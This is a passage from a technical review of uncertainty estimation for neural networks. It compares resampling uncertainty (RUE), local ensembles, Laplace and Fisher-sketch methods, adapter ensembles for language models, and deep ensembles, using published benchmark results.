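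Dawid and colleagues cite earlier work in which influence functions stayed meaningful whatever the exact damping. Laplace scores for inputs that break a pattern clearly don't have this property, so it is worth checking. The check takes little computation once the $K$ steepest eigenvectors are in memory, because

$$s^2_{\text{Laplace}}(x) \approx \sum_{j\le K}\frac{a_j^2}{\lambda_j+\alpha} + \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\|g(x)\|^2-\sum_{j\le K}a_j^2\Big),$$

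and only $\alpha$ changes between runs.

1. Collect ordinary held-out inputs and a second set in which some relationship is deliberately broken, for instance by shuffling one feature between cases.
2. Score both sets with the chosen damping, a tenth of it and ten times as much.
3. Compare the rankings, including whether the altered inputs still rank above the ordinary ones.
4. For each input, calculate the share of the squared score that comes from the last term. When this share is high, the size of the score mostly reflects the prior.

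At (4, 0) the share is 97% with damping of 1, and at (4, 4) it is zero.

The same test is less conclusive for RUE. If the score rises sharply as the damping falls, the input depends on nearly flat directions. In the example with an eigenvalue of 0.01, lowering the damping from 1 to 0.1 and then to 0.01 raises the score at (4, 0) from 0.12 to 0.56 and then to 3.0. But a steady score proves little, because RUE also stays steady when the input depends on an exactly flat direction.

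### RUE and local ensembles on a physics problem

Dawid and colleagues applied both scores to the same scientific problem, but to different networks. Their networks classify the lowest-energy state of a chain of quantum particles that hop between neighbouring sites and repel each other. The particles spread evenly along the chain when the repulsion is weak and settle on every other site when it is strong. The researchers put the transition at a repulsion of 1, in units of the hopping strength.

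They tested local ensembles on a network with 720 weights and a chain of 12 sites. The test states included some whose components they had randomly shuffled, so that these no longer described a state of the system. They set $m$ to 12, the smallest value at which the scores of all the test states began to level off. Every shuffled state then had a clearly higher score than its neighbours. The network's own confidence identified some of the shuffled states but missed others, particularly between repulsions of 0.75 and 2. The network was more confident about one shuffled state than about the genuine states next to it.

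For RUE, they trained two networks with 1,675 weights each, one on chains of 12 sites and one on chains of 14. The scores were highest just above the transition, where the networks misclassified states. They stayed elevated for some distance beyond it, where the predictions were correct but the training data had few similar states. With a fixed threshold, the uncertain region ran from 1 to 3.6 for the shorter chain and from 1 to 2.8 for the longer one. The narrower region fits the physics, because the transition is sharper in longer chains. The resampled losses differed by only about 0.1%, perhaps partly because of the heavy damping.

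These results fit the eigenvector formulas. Shuffled states depend on directions that no genuine state constrains, while the region around the transition has few training examples, and the network fits it poorly. Nobody ran RUE on the shuffled states, so we don't know whether RUE would have missed them. Both scores used the gradient of the loss, computed with the predicted label in place of the true one, so they partly reflect the network's confidence. For genuine states, the local ensemble score mostly rose and fell with the loss.

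### Matching the question to a score

| Question about a prediction | Score to use | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Would another training sample of the same size have changed it? | RUE | Training errors are not close to zero, and the damping is not so heavy that it hides nearly flat directions |
| Do nearby models that fit the data equally well disagree about it? | Local ensemble | The training loss stays almost the same along the directions kept as flat |
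| Does the input break a pattern that always held in training? | Local ensemble, or Laplace with correlations between weights | The ranking survives a tenfold change in damping, or a different $m$ |
| What is the error bar for an ordinary input? | RUE, or Laplace with an estimated noise variance | The size of the score against errors on held-out data |
| What is the error bar for an input that depends on flat directions? | Laplace, as a statement of the prior | The share of the score that comes from the prior |
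| Are the model's assumptions about noise wrong? | RUE compared with a correctly scaled Laplace score | The network has not simply memorised its training data |
| Would training from another random seed have changed it? | None of the three; train several networks | The number of networks |

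## Running the methods on large networks and language models

Memory usually limits these methods before computing time does. A local ensemble stores a set of steep directions, and RUE in its original form stores one vector per training example. Each direction or vector has one entry per network weight, and each entry takes four bytes in 32-bit format. The table gives the storage for a language model with 7 billion weights and for an adapter with 10 million. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that engineers train while the original model stays frozen.

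| What to store | 7 billion weights | 10 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| One eigenvector | 28 GB | 40 MB |
| 3,000 eigenvectors, as in the CelebA test | 84 TB | 120 GB |
| RUE's matrix for 10,000 training examples | 280 TB | 400 GB |
| The full Hessian | 196 million TB | 400 TB |

The A100, a widely used data-centre processor, has at most 80 GB of memory, enough for two eigenvectors of the large model and little else. This rules out the original forms of both methods for the full model. For the adapter, the full Hessian is still too large to store, but a thousand eigenvectors would fit.

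### What each shortcut gives up

The Lanczos iteration uses Hessian-vector products, so it doesn't need to build the full Hessian, but it still has to store the eigenvectors. Computing these products also requires the training data, which outsiders don't have for most pretrained language models.

The Fisher information matrix needs only first derivatives. It averages squared gradients over labels $y$ drawn from the model's own predictions:

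$$F = \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb E_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x_i)}\big[\nabla\log p(y\mid x_i)\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x_i)^\top\big].$$

For the usual losses it equals the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, so it too leaves out the network's own curvature.

The Fisher matrix is as large as the Hessian, so large networks need a further approximation. Kronecker factoring treats each layer separately and approximates its block of the matrix by the Kronecker product of two small matrices, the covariance $A$ of the layer's inputs and the covariance $B$ of the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, which has 16.8 million weights, the full block would take about 1,100 TB, while $A$ and $B$ together take 134 MB. The product can be inverted by inverting the two small matrices, since $(A\otimes B)^{-1} = A^{-1}\otimes B^{-1}$. The approximation ignores all interactions between layers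 and treats a layer's inputs and gradients as unrelated. EKFAC refines it by keeping the eigenvectors of the product but correcting the eigenvalues.

Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, used EKFAC to compute a close relative of RUE. Their score is the sandwich formula with each training residual $e_i$ enlarged to

$$\hat u_i = \frac{e_i}{1-h_i}, \qquad h_i = g(x_i)^\top \tilde F^{-1} g(x_i),$$

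where $\tilde F$ is the damped Fisher matrix and $h_i$ measures how strongly example $i$ determines its own prediction. The correction makes up for the underestimate that plain influence functions gave in the three-point example. For the third point $h_3 = 9/14$, and dividing their estimate of 0.032 by $5/14$ gives the true effect of 0.090.

On CIFAR-10, this score identified misclassified images with an AUROC of 0.86 for a convolutional network and 0.75 for a vision transformer. A deep ensemble of ten networks reached 0.88 and 0.80. For the transformer, the ensemble took hours to train, while the score took minutes to compute. Computing the score from only the last layer avoids Kronecker factoring, because that layer's matrix is small, but the AUROCs fell to 0.82 and 0.71.

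Keeping only the eigenvectors of highest curvature seems to suit local ensembles better than RUE, whose influence functions also need the directions of low curvature. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) compared EKFAC with a method that keeps only the dominant eigenvectors, using a language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of text. The dominant-eigenvector method gave poor influence estimates and took about 120 times as much computation per pair of examples as EKFAC.

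### SCOD: sketching the Fisher matrix

*Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) introduces SCOD, a method that estimates the steep directions in a single pass through the data without separating the layers. SCOD multiplies the Fisher matrix by random matrices and keeps only the much smaller products, called a sketch.

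Let $G(x)$ be the matrix of the network's output gradients at input $x$, scaled so that $G(x)G(x)^\top$ is the Fisher matrix for that input alone. For a single numerical output with a noise variance of 1, $G(x)$ is the prediction gradient $g(x)$. With $N$ weights and $M$ training examples, the preparation is as follows.

1. Draw two random matrices, $\Omega$ and $\Psi$, with $N$ columns each and $T$ rows between them.
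2. For each training example, calculate $G(x_i)$ by backpropagation, once per output.
3. Add $\frac1M(\Omega G)G^\top$ and $\frac1M(\Psi G)G^\top$ to two running totals. Multiplying in this order never creates an $N\times N$ matrix.
4. After the last example, recover the $k$ largest eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of the average Fisher matrix, and their eigenvectors $u_j$, from the totals.

The score is the average change in the predicted distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, when the weights vary according to a Laplace posterior. With prior variance $\epsilon^2$, it comes to

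$$s(x) \approx \epsilon^2\Big(\|G(x)\|^2 - \sum_{j\le k}\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+1/(2M\epsilon^2)}\,\|u_j^\top G(x)\|^2\Big).$$

This is close to a squared local ensemble score. With 5,000 examples and $\epsilon=1$, the constant in the denominator is 0.0001, so SCOD removes 99% of the squared component along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01. For a two-class model that gives one class probability $p$, the score also contains the factor $p(1-p)$. It therefore partly reflects the model's ordinary confidence, although Sharma and colleagues stress that they don't use that confidence directly.

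The sketch requires fewer passes through the data but doesn't save memory. The theoretically recommended $T$ is at least $6k+4$, so the sketch takes about six times as much space as the eigenvectors it produces. For 100 eigenvectors, the sketch takes 24 GB for the 10-million-weight adapter and 17 TB for the 7-billion-weight model.

Sharma and colleagues tested SCOD on six tasks, each with a set of unfamiliar inputs. For example, they trained one network on red wines and tested it on white ones. TaxiNet, a network with 11 million weights, estimates a taxiing aircraft's position from a wing camera. Its unfamiliar images came from different weather and times of day. The table gives the AUROC for detecting the unfamiliar inputs. The last column uses the entropy of the network's output.

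| Task | SCOD | SCOD, last layers | Local ensemble | Laplace, Kronecker | Deep ensemble | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.966 | 0.963 | 0.933 | 0.945 | 0.870 | – |
| Angle of a rotated digit | 0.909 | 0.952 | 0.677 | 0.779 | 0.788 | – |
| TaxiNet | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.842 | 0.994 | 1.000 | – |
| Digits, two classes | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| Digits, five classes | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.965 | 0.958 |
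| CIFAR-10, five classes | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.920 | – | 0.922 |

SCOD helped most on the first three tasks, where the network outputs a number without a confidence estimate. For classifiers, its advantage over entropy was small, and on CIFAR-10 the full version did worse than entropy. Restricting SCOD to the last 15% of the layers raised the AUROC to 0.932. This also freed enough memory for 30 eigenvectors instead of 12, so the gain may not come only from the choice of layers. The restricted version took 57 milliseconds per image, compared with 141 for full SCOD, 840 for Laplace and 11 for an ordinary prediction.

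The gap between SCOD and local ensembles on rotated digits is surprising, because the two methods compute similar scores and both used 50 eigenvectors. Sharma and colleagues suggest that random batches gave local ensembles poor eigenvectors on large problems, but here they used the whole data set. The Hessian is a more likely cause. Sharma and colleagues state that the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix for ReLU networks, but weights in different layers multiply each other, so their mixed second derivatives are generally not zero. Those terms can change which directions count as steep when the training errors are not zero.

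### FOLD: curvature on the new input

SCOD and local ensembles measure curvature on the training data. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured it on the test inputs instead in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian was 203 on familiar images, 1,228 on images of similar kinds of object ("near" OOD) and 3,417 on digits, textures and scenes ("far" OOD). On ImageNet the values were 702, 1,171 and 1,972.

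High curvature on an input means that small weight changes affect the model's loss there. It doesn't show whether the training data rule those changes out. In the linear model of the lung and the drain, the curvature on a single patient is the squared length of the prediction gradient. It therefore ranks the two patients in the wrong order, as a local ensemble with $m=0$ does.

Park and colleagues avoid the cost of the full Hessian by taking second derivatives with respect to the features that enter the last layer. Their score, FOLD, is the trace of this smaller matrix. For class probabilities $p_k$ and last-layer weight vectors $w_k$, it works out as

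$$\sum_k p_k\|w_k\|^2 - \Big\|\sum_k p_kw_k\Big\|^2,$$

which is the spread of the weight vectors under the predicted probabilities. With two classes it reduces to $p(1-p)\|w_1-w_2\|^2$, so it ranks inputs exactly as the predicted probability does. Before computing the probabilities, FOLD also divides the features by a power $\alpha$ of their length, because long feature vectors make a network look certain.

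The calculation takes about as long as an ordinary prediction and needs almost no preparation. FOLD's average AUROC over four image benchmarks was 87.20%. Adding ReAct, an existing method that clips unusually large activations, raised this to 87.91%, 1.63 percentage points above the best of 13 other methods. At a true positive rate of 95%, the false positive rate fell to 40.12%, 2.30 points below that of the best competitor on that measure.

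These gains depend on using some unfamiliar images to choose $\alpha$. When Park and colleagues chose it from familiar images alone, FOLD's average AUROC was 86.24%, compared with 86.23% for a nearest-neighbour method. The 13 methods they compared with FOLD did not include SCOD, local ensembles or RUE.

### Language models: different weights or different samples

A language model generates text by repeatedly drawing the next token, a word or part of a word, from a predicted distribution, so a single model can give several answers to the same prompt. Semantic entropy groups these answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. The weights stay fixed, so the result describes the model's own distribution, and a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is rated as certain. Resampling and local ensembles estimate how the distribution would change with different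 weights.

*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) measures the two separately. It uses five randomly sampled answers from a single model for one, and for the other it uses one answer from each of five models fine-tuned with different seeds, which always choose the most likely token. Many language-model papers use the bootstrap for a different purpose. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, resamples the test questions to put error bars on average performance.

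Underdetermination occurs in language models too. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) describes an experiment that changed the weights by a factor of order $10^{-5}$ at a sensitive point in pretraining. After 200 more steps, the loss on held-out text was close to that of the unchanged run, but the most likely next token differed in 35.7% of cases and the benchmark answer differed in 16.2%.

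### Ensembles of adapters

Most current work varies only adapters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds a product of two thin matrices, $W = W_0 + BA$. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the adapter has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Several adapters can share one copy of the large model, so an ensemble takes little extra memory, but each prediction still takes one forward pass per adapter.

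In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) come closest to a bootstrap at this scale. They trained five adapters for each of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, each adapter on its own bootstrap sample of the fine-tuning data. The adapters also differed in seed, rank, learning rate and the layers they modified. They scored each answer by the lowest probability any adapter gave it. The model commits to an answer only if this score exceeds the highest probability any adapter gives to any alternative.

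The next table shows AUROCs for Gemma-2-9B on two question-answering data sets, CoQA and TriviaQA. The first two columns are for detecting wrong answers, and the last two are for detecting questions whose supporting passage the researchers replaced with another.

| Score | Wrong, CoQA | Wrong, TriviaQA without passage | Replaced passage, CoQA | Replaced passage, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, entropy | 0.786 | 0.729 | 0.739 | 0.568 |
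| Original model, semantic entropy of 16 answers | 0.709 | 0.723 | 0.698 | 0.675 |
| One adapter, Laplace | 0.812 | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.694 |
| Five adapters, entropy of the average | 0.806 | 0.777 | 0.830 | 0.683 |
| Five adapters, mutual information | 0.723 | 0.706 | 0.854 | 0.723 |
| Five adapters, lowest probability | 0.844 | 0.833 | 0.873 | 0.882 |

Mutual information, which isolates disagreement between adapters, was better than entropy at detecting replaced passages and worse at detecting wrong answers. This may be because adapters are often uncertain about the same ordinary questions or make the same mistakes on them. The lowest probability reflects both uncertainty and disagreement, but mutual information detected replaced passages better on Qwen2.5-7B.

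The sampled answers in the table came from the original model, while the other methods used fine-tuned adapters, so the table does not separate the effect of varying the weights from the effect of fine-tuning. It also does not isolate the effect of the bootstrap, because Manchingal and colleagues changed the resample together with the other settings.

Resampling the training data may matter more for fine-tuned language models than for image classifiers trained from scratch. In Vary and colleagues' retraining experiments, the seed accounted for less than a third of the variance in both fine-tuned language models. If similar shares hold for adapters on larger models, an ensemble that varies only the seed misses most of the variation. Jain and Bates resampled the data for a small language model on AG News, but there still seems to be no test that separates the effect of the seed from that of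 the data in models with billions of weights.

### Laplace approximations over adapter weights

Laplace-LoRA starts from one fine-tuned adapter. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) sets out the procedure.

1. Compute a Kronecker-factored Fisher matrix $F$ for the adapter weights.
2. Take $\Sigma = (F+\lambda I)^{-1}$ as their covariance, where $\lambda$ is the prior precision.
3. For a new input, calculate the gradients $J$ of the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Their approximate covariance is $J\Sigma J^\top$.
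4. Draw logits from this Gaussian, convert each draw to probabilities and average them.

The method avoids training more adapters, but it needs backpropagation for every new input. According to *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), the Kronecker factors are still so large that the original implementation had to compress them further.

In the Gemma experiments, Laplace ranked answers fairly well but often gave the wrong level of confidence. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.271 on CoQA and 0.435 on TriviaQA with the passage, compared with 0.080 and 0.045 for the five-adapter ensemble. Laplace did better on OpenBookQA's multiple-choice questions, with an error of 0.009 against the ensemble's 0.017.

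The prior precision $\lambda$ may be part of the problem. Engineers usually fine-tune adapters without a prior, but selecting $\lambda$ by marginal likelihood assumes that training ended at the peak of the posterior. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) estimates a suitable $\lambda$ before fine-tuning. With ordinary fine-tuning, selection by marginal likelihood gave values orders of magnitude below that estimate. When training included the prior, the selected values were close to the estimate, and the choice of $\lambda$ affected NLL much less.

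Other Bayesian methods learn a distribution over adapter weights during fine-tuning. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) applies one such method to models with up to 30 billion weights. These methods can still be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar questions. In the tests of *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026), C-LoRA had a calibration error of 6.5% on OpenBookQA, the data set used for fine-tuning, but 26% on chemistry questions and 30% on physics questions. Accuracy fell from 87% on OpenBookQA to 46% on chemistry and 40% on physics.

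### Random changes to pretrained weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, varied all the weights of a language model without computing any curvature. Their method, RandOpt, creates altered models by adding Gaussian noise to the weights (up to 5,000 models in their experiments) and tests each one on a small set of task examples. It keeps the best 50 and takes a majority vote of their answers. Each noise vector can be regenerated from its seed, so the ensemble can be stored as 50 seeds and noise scales instead of 50 vectors of 28 GB each.

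On models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, RandOpt's vote among 50 models mostly matched or beat standard fine-tuning methods at equal training computation, though it took 50 times as much computation per answer as a single model. RandOpt selects models that do better on one task, and those models tend to do worse on others, so they are not a local ensemble. Gan and Isola measured accuracy on whole tasks but did not test whether disagreement among the 50 models identifies wrong answers.

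The altered models also may not differ in how they fit the training data. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) reproduces the gains with a frozen model by adding a fixed random bias to its logits, so disagreement among the altered models might come from shifted preferences between tokens instead. To imitate a local ensemble more closely, one could keep every altered model whose loss on text like the original training data stays within a tolerance, then measure how much their answers vary.

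### The missing tests

Nobody appears to have tested RUE or the local ensemble score on a language model with billions of weights. Nodet and George leave generative transformers to future work. RUE needs influence functions, and the evidence on those is discouraging at this size. In a small test on Pythia-2.8B, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) found that EKFAC estimates of influence performed poorly and that repeating the calculation with the same settings sometimes gave different estimates.

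Testing local ensembles on a fine-tuned adapter looks feasible. A thousand eigenvectors of a 10-million-weight adapter take 40 GB, and the method could use the gradient of an answer's log probability as the prediction gradient. LoRA adds some flat directions, because multiplying $B$ by an invertible matrix and $A$ by its inverse leaves $BA$ unchanged, but moving along them changes no prediction, so they contribute nothing to the score. A more serious limit is that the adapter's flat directions cover only what the fine-tuning data do not determine. An error from pretraining can remain in every version of the adapter, and the score would then be low despite the error.

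## How the methods compare with deep ensembles and Bayesian approximations

RUE and local ensembles don't require training several networks. Judging how much quality this sacrifices calls for testing every method on the same networks and data. Most published comparisons, including the one in the RUE paper, do not meet this standard.

### RUE's forecasts and three rivals

Schulam and Saria turned RUE's scores into probability forecasts and compared the forecasts' NLL with published figures for three methods that need special training: deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and probabilistic backpropagation. The last is a Bayesian method that keeps a mean and a variance for every weight and updates both during training. Each RUE forecast is a normal distribution centred on the network's prediction. Its variance is the squared RUE score plus a noise variance, which they estimated from the training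 errors and kept the same for all inputs.

The table gives the NLLs on the eight regression data sets, where lower is better. The second column gives the number of training examples the competing methods had for each one RUE had.

| Data set | Rivals' examples per RUE example | Probabilistic backpropagation | Dropout | Deep ensemble | RUE | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 1 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.39 | 2.54 | 4.12 |
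| Concrete | 1 | 3.16 | 3.04 | 3.05 | 3.36 | 4.09 |
| Energy | 1 | 2.04 | 1.99 | 1.40 | 2.27 | 3.66 |
| Kin8nm | 12 | −0.90 | −0.95 | −1.19 | −0.34 | 0.11 |
| Naval | 18 | −3.73 | −3.80 | −4.17 | −3.33 | −2.74 |
| Power | 14 | 2.84 | 2.80 | 2.78 | 2.88 | 4.51 |
| Wine | 2 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.47 |
| Yacht | 1 | 1.63 | 1.55 | 1.18 | 3.02 | 3.88 |

RUE beat probabilistic backpropagation on housing but trailed all three rivals on every other dataset. The deep ensemble led RUE by 0.15 on housing, which means it typically gave the actual price about 1.2 times the probability density that RUE did. On yacht it led by 1.84, a factor of more than six. Schulam and Saria call RUE competitive on housing, power and wine, which is fair, but the comparison covers eight datasets.

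The comparison isn't like for like. Schulam and Saria copied the figures for the competing methods from Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who had taken those for dropout and probabilistic backpropagation from earlier papers. Those experiments used 90% of each data set for training. Schulam and Saria did the same for the four smaller sets, but used only about 600 examples from each of the larger ones. RUE's deficits on Kin8nm, naval and power are therefore weak evidence about RUE. (Another version of the deep-ensemble paper gives −5.63 for naval, which would nearly triple the gap there.) The Laplace column is also unfair, because Schulam and Saria describe no fitted noise scale for the Laplace covariance.

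Training sizes did match on yacht and energy, where RUE still scored much worse than the ensemble. The noise model is a likely reason, because each network in a deep ensemble learns a separate noise variance for every input, while RUE adds the same variance to every prediction. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested a single network with learned noise. It scored 2.55 on housing, about the same as RUE, and 1.61 on energy, which closes about three quarters of the gap between RUE and the ensemble.

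On the yacht dataset, Schulam and Saria's network may have been less accurate than the deep ensemble. A forecast of constant, correctly chosen width would score 3.02 if its typical error were about 5, whereas the deep ensemble's typical error was 1.58. Schulam and Saria trained with squared error. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that an ensemble trained this way had an error of 2.78 on yacht, about twice the 1.43 of a single network that also learned to predict the noise.

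The one-step bootstrap also suggests that the spread hardly mattered in this test. It used the same networks and noise variances as RUE, and its NLL was within 0.05 of RUE's on seven of the eight data sets. But a forecast needs some allowance for noise. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues treated the spread of five networks as the entire variance, the NLL on housing rose to 17.28. On a data set of song release years, the 80% intervals from such an ensemble contained only 20% of the outcomes.

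So the NLL table mostly compares noise models and networks. Whether a reliability score ranks bad predictions above good ones matters more, but Schulam and Saria didn't include deep ensembles in their ranking test. The closest comparison is Nodet and George's on CIFAR-10, where a method closely related to RUE identified a convolutional network's errors almost as well as ten networks did.

### Why nearby models differ less

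The success of deep ensembles was at first hard to explain. They came from the bootstrap but worked better without it, and they beat Bayesian methods that had a firmer theoretical basis. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) gave an influential explanation in *Deep Ensembles*. They proposed that common Bayesian approximations explore the area around one solution, while separate training runs reach solutions that make different predictions.

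To test this, they trained image classifiers from several random seeds and also sampled new networks around each trained one. They sampled in four ways:

- moving the weights in random directions
- applying dropout
- drawing each weight from a Gaussian fitted to its recent values in training
- drawing the weights from a Gaussian that also captured how they had moved together

For each sampled network, they measured the share $d$ of test images on which its label differed from the original network's. An inaccurate network disagrees more often simply because it makes more mistakes, so they divided by its error rate. With accuracy $a$, the diversity is

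$$\frac{d}{1-a}.$$

At a given accuracy, separately trained networks were more diverse than networks sampled by any of the four methods. The sampled networks could disagree more with the original, but only by becoming less accurate. This held on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the advantage of separate training was larger for harder tasks and more powerful networks.

The weights of networks from different seeds were almost perpendicular to each other, and the loss rises sharply on the straight line between two such networks. Curved paths of low loss connect them, but the predictions change considerably along these paths. A method that uses the gradient and Hessian at one solution cannot follow such a path, because its extrapolation from that solution becomes inaccurate long before it reaches another.

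*How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) cites a finding that training runs end up in the same low-loss region if they split after a certain point early in training, even if they then use different data orders. This is consistent with the results of Sluijterman and colleagues, whose late restarts kept each refit close to its original network.

Fort and colleagues didn't test RUE or local ensembles. A network's weights can move further in flat directions than in random ones before the fit suffers, so a local ensemble might do somewhat better than the four methods they tested. The correlations between local ensemble scores and retrained networks also suggest that a score can rank inputs well even if the spread of predictions behind it is too small.

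### Adding local structure to each member

Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) found in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* that combining deep ensembles with Bayesian approximations helps when the ensemble is small but not when it is large. The two methods could complement each other because separate training runs may find different solutions, while Bayesian approximations may describe the surroundings of each one.

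They used four data sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SST-2 (sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative) and QM9 (energies of small molecules). CIFAR-10 had two architectures and the others one each. They trained every model 30 times from different initial weights, and then fitted three approximations around each trained network:

- SWAG
- a Laplace approximation over the last layer only
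- the same Laplace approximation refined by a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible transformations that bends a Gaussian into a more flexible shape

For an ensemble of $K$ networks, the combined distribution over weights is

$$q(\theta) = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K q_k(\theta),$$

where $q_k$ is the approximation around network $k$. A plain deep ensemble is the special case in which each $q_k$ has shrunk to a single point. Jordahn and colleagues also included stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which uses only the centre of each SWAG distribution, so it too has a single point per member.

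They drew 30 random combinations of networks for each ensemble size and ranked the five methods from 1 (best) to 5 by likelihood on ordinary test data. The table gives the average ranks.

| Method | 1 network | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| SWA | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
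| Laplace with flow | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

For one network, every approximation helps and SWAG helps most. By ten members, the plain ensemble leads.

Ranks hide the size of the differences, so the next table gives the NLLs themselves for plain ensembles and SWAG.

| Data | 1, plain | 1, SWAG | 5, plain | 5, SWAG | 20, plain | 20, SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller network | 0.222 | 0.180 | 0.151 | 0.149 | 0.139 | 0.143 |
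| CIFAR-10, larger network | 0.215 | 0.146 | 0.134 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.127 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.022 | 0.960 | 0.799 | 0.802 | 0.755 | 0.772 |
| SST-2 | 0.412 | 0.401 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.388 | 0.397 |
| QM9 | −3.091 | −3.152 | −3.331 | −3.360 | −3.356 | −3.382 |

At 20 members the differences are small, and SWAG stays ahead on QM9. The reported standard errors are tiny, but they probably understate the uncertainty because all the ensembles come from the same 30 networks. Two random ensembles of 20 share about 13 members.

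The number of networks mattered much more than the choice of approximation. Five plain networks beat a single network with SWAG in every row, and two sometimes did. For the smaller CIFAR-10 network, SWAG's 100 extra passes through the data doubled the training, so one network with SWAG needed about as much computation as two plain ones, not counting the search over 21 learning rates that Jordahn and colleagues ran to tune SWAG. The two plain networks scored 0.175, slightly better than SWAG's 0.180, and on CIFAR-100 they scored 0.885 against 0.960. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, where SWAG needed only 25 extra passes after 200, one network with SWAG beat two plain ones (0.146 against 0.161).

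Jordahn and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for why a better description of each solution would make a large ensemble worse. A lack of weight samples wasn't the problem, because the results stopped improving by 200 samples. Weighting the members equally wasn't the problem either, because weights chosen using validation data came out almost exactly equal.

A more promising explanation is that they had tuned each member separately. Suppose that every member is 80% confident and right 80% of the time, and that the members err on different inputs. Their average will be right more than 80% of the time, but its confidence cannot exceed 80%, so the ensemble is underconfident. Plain networks are usually overconfident, and averaging corrects some of that. On CIFAR-100, the last-layer Laplace approximation cut the calibration error of a single network from 0.066 to 0.025, but an ensemble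 of 20 networks using the approximation had an error of 0.082, compared with 0.049 for the plain ensemble.

Shrinking the distributions around the members improved the likelihood in nearly every case tested, which fits this explanation. For SWAG on CIFAR-10, an intermediate width beat both the full distribution and the plain ensemble, mainly with five or ten members. So local structure might still help if the ensemble were tuned as a whole.

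Part of SWAG's benefit also comes from averaging weights rather than from representing local uncertainty. SWAG centres each distribution on an average of many weight settings, and SWA uses the same average without any spread around it. With 20 ensemble members, SWA beat SWAG on QM9, CIFAR-100 and the smaller CIFAR-10 network.

Local structure improved the detection of unfamiliar inputs, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs. In small ensembles, it also improved likelihood on ordinary data. With 10 or 20 members, the AUROC was still higher than for plain ensembles, but only "by a very small margin", and predictions on ordinary data got worse. On CIFAR-100 with 20 members, local structure raised NLL by between 0.017 for SWAG and 0.050 for the Laplace approximation with a flow. No approximation was best at detection on every data set.

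Jordahn and colleagues recommend plain ensembles to anyone who can store and run enough networks, and last-layer Laplace to those who can't. They didn't try applying RUE to each ensemble member, which would be interesting because RUE estimates the data variability that a deep ensemble misses. SWAG and Laplace aren't designed specifically for that.

### One larger network in place of several

A more basic objection to deep ensembles is that the same computation could go into a single larger network. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found that a larger network with the same accuracy as an ensemble also matches it in most other respects.

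They began with what the spread adds. Let $U(p) = 1-\sum_k p_k^2$ measure the uncertainty in a set of class probabilities. For an ensemble with average prediction $\bar p$,

$$U(\bar p) = \sum_k \mathrm{Var}[p_k] + \mathbb E[U(p)],$$

so the ensemble's uncertainty is the spread between members plus the members' average uncertainty. For example, if one model gives a tumour a 90% chance of being malignant and another gives it 10%, each has an uncertainty of 0.18. The average prediction of 50% has an uncertainty of 0.5, and the spread supplies the remaining 0.32.

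As expected, the spread among the ensemble members' predictions was larger on shifted images than on ordinary test images. But among images on which the individual members were equally uncertain, the spread was nearly the same whether or not the image was shifted. The difference was at most a few percentage points across ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. On these data sets, the spread therefore added little information about the shift beyond the members' own confidence.

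The second comparison used the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome. An ensemble improves on its average member by exactly the spread:

$$\mathbb E[B(p)] - B(\bar p) = \sum_k \mathrm{Var}[p_k].$$

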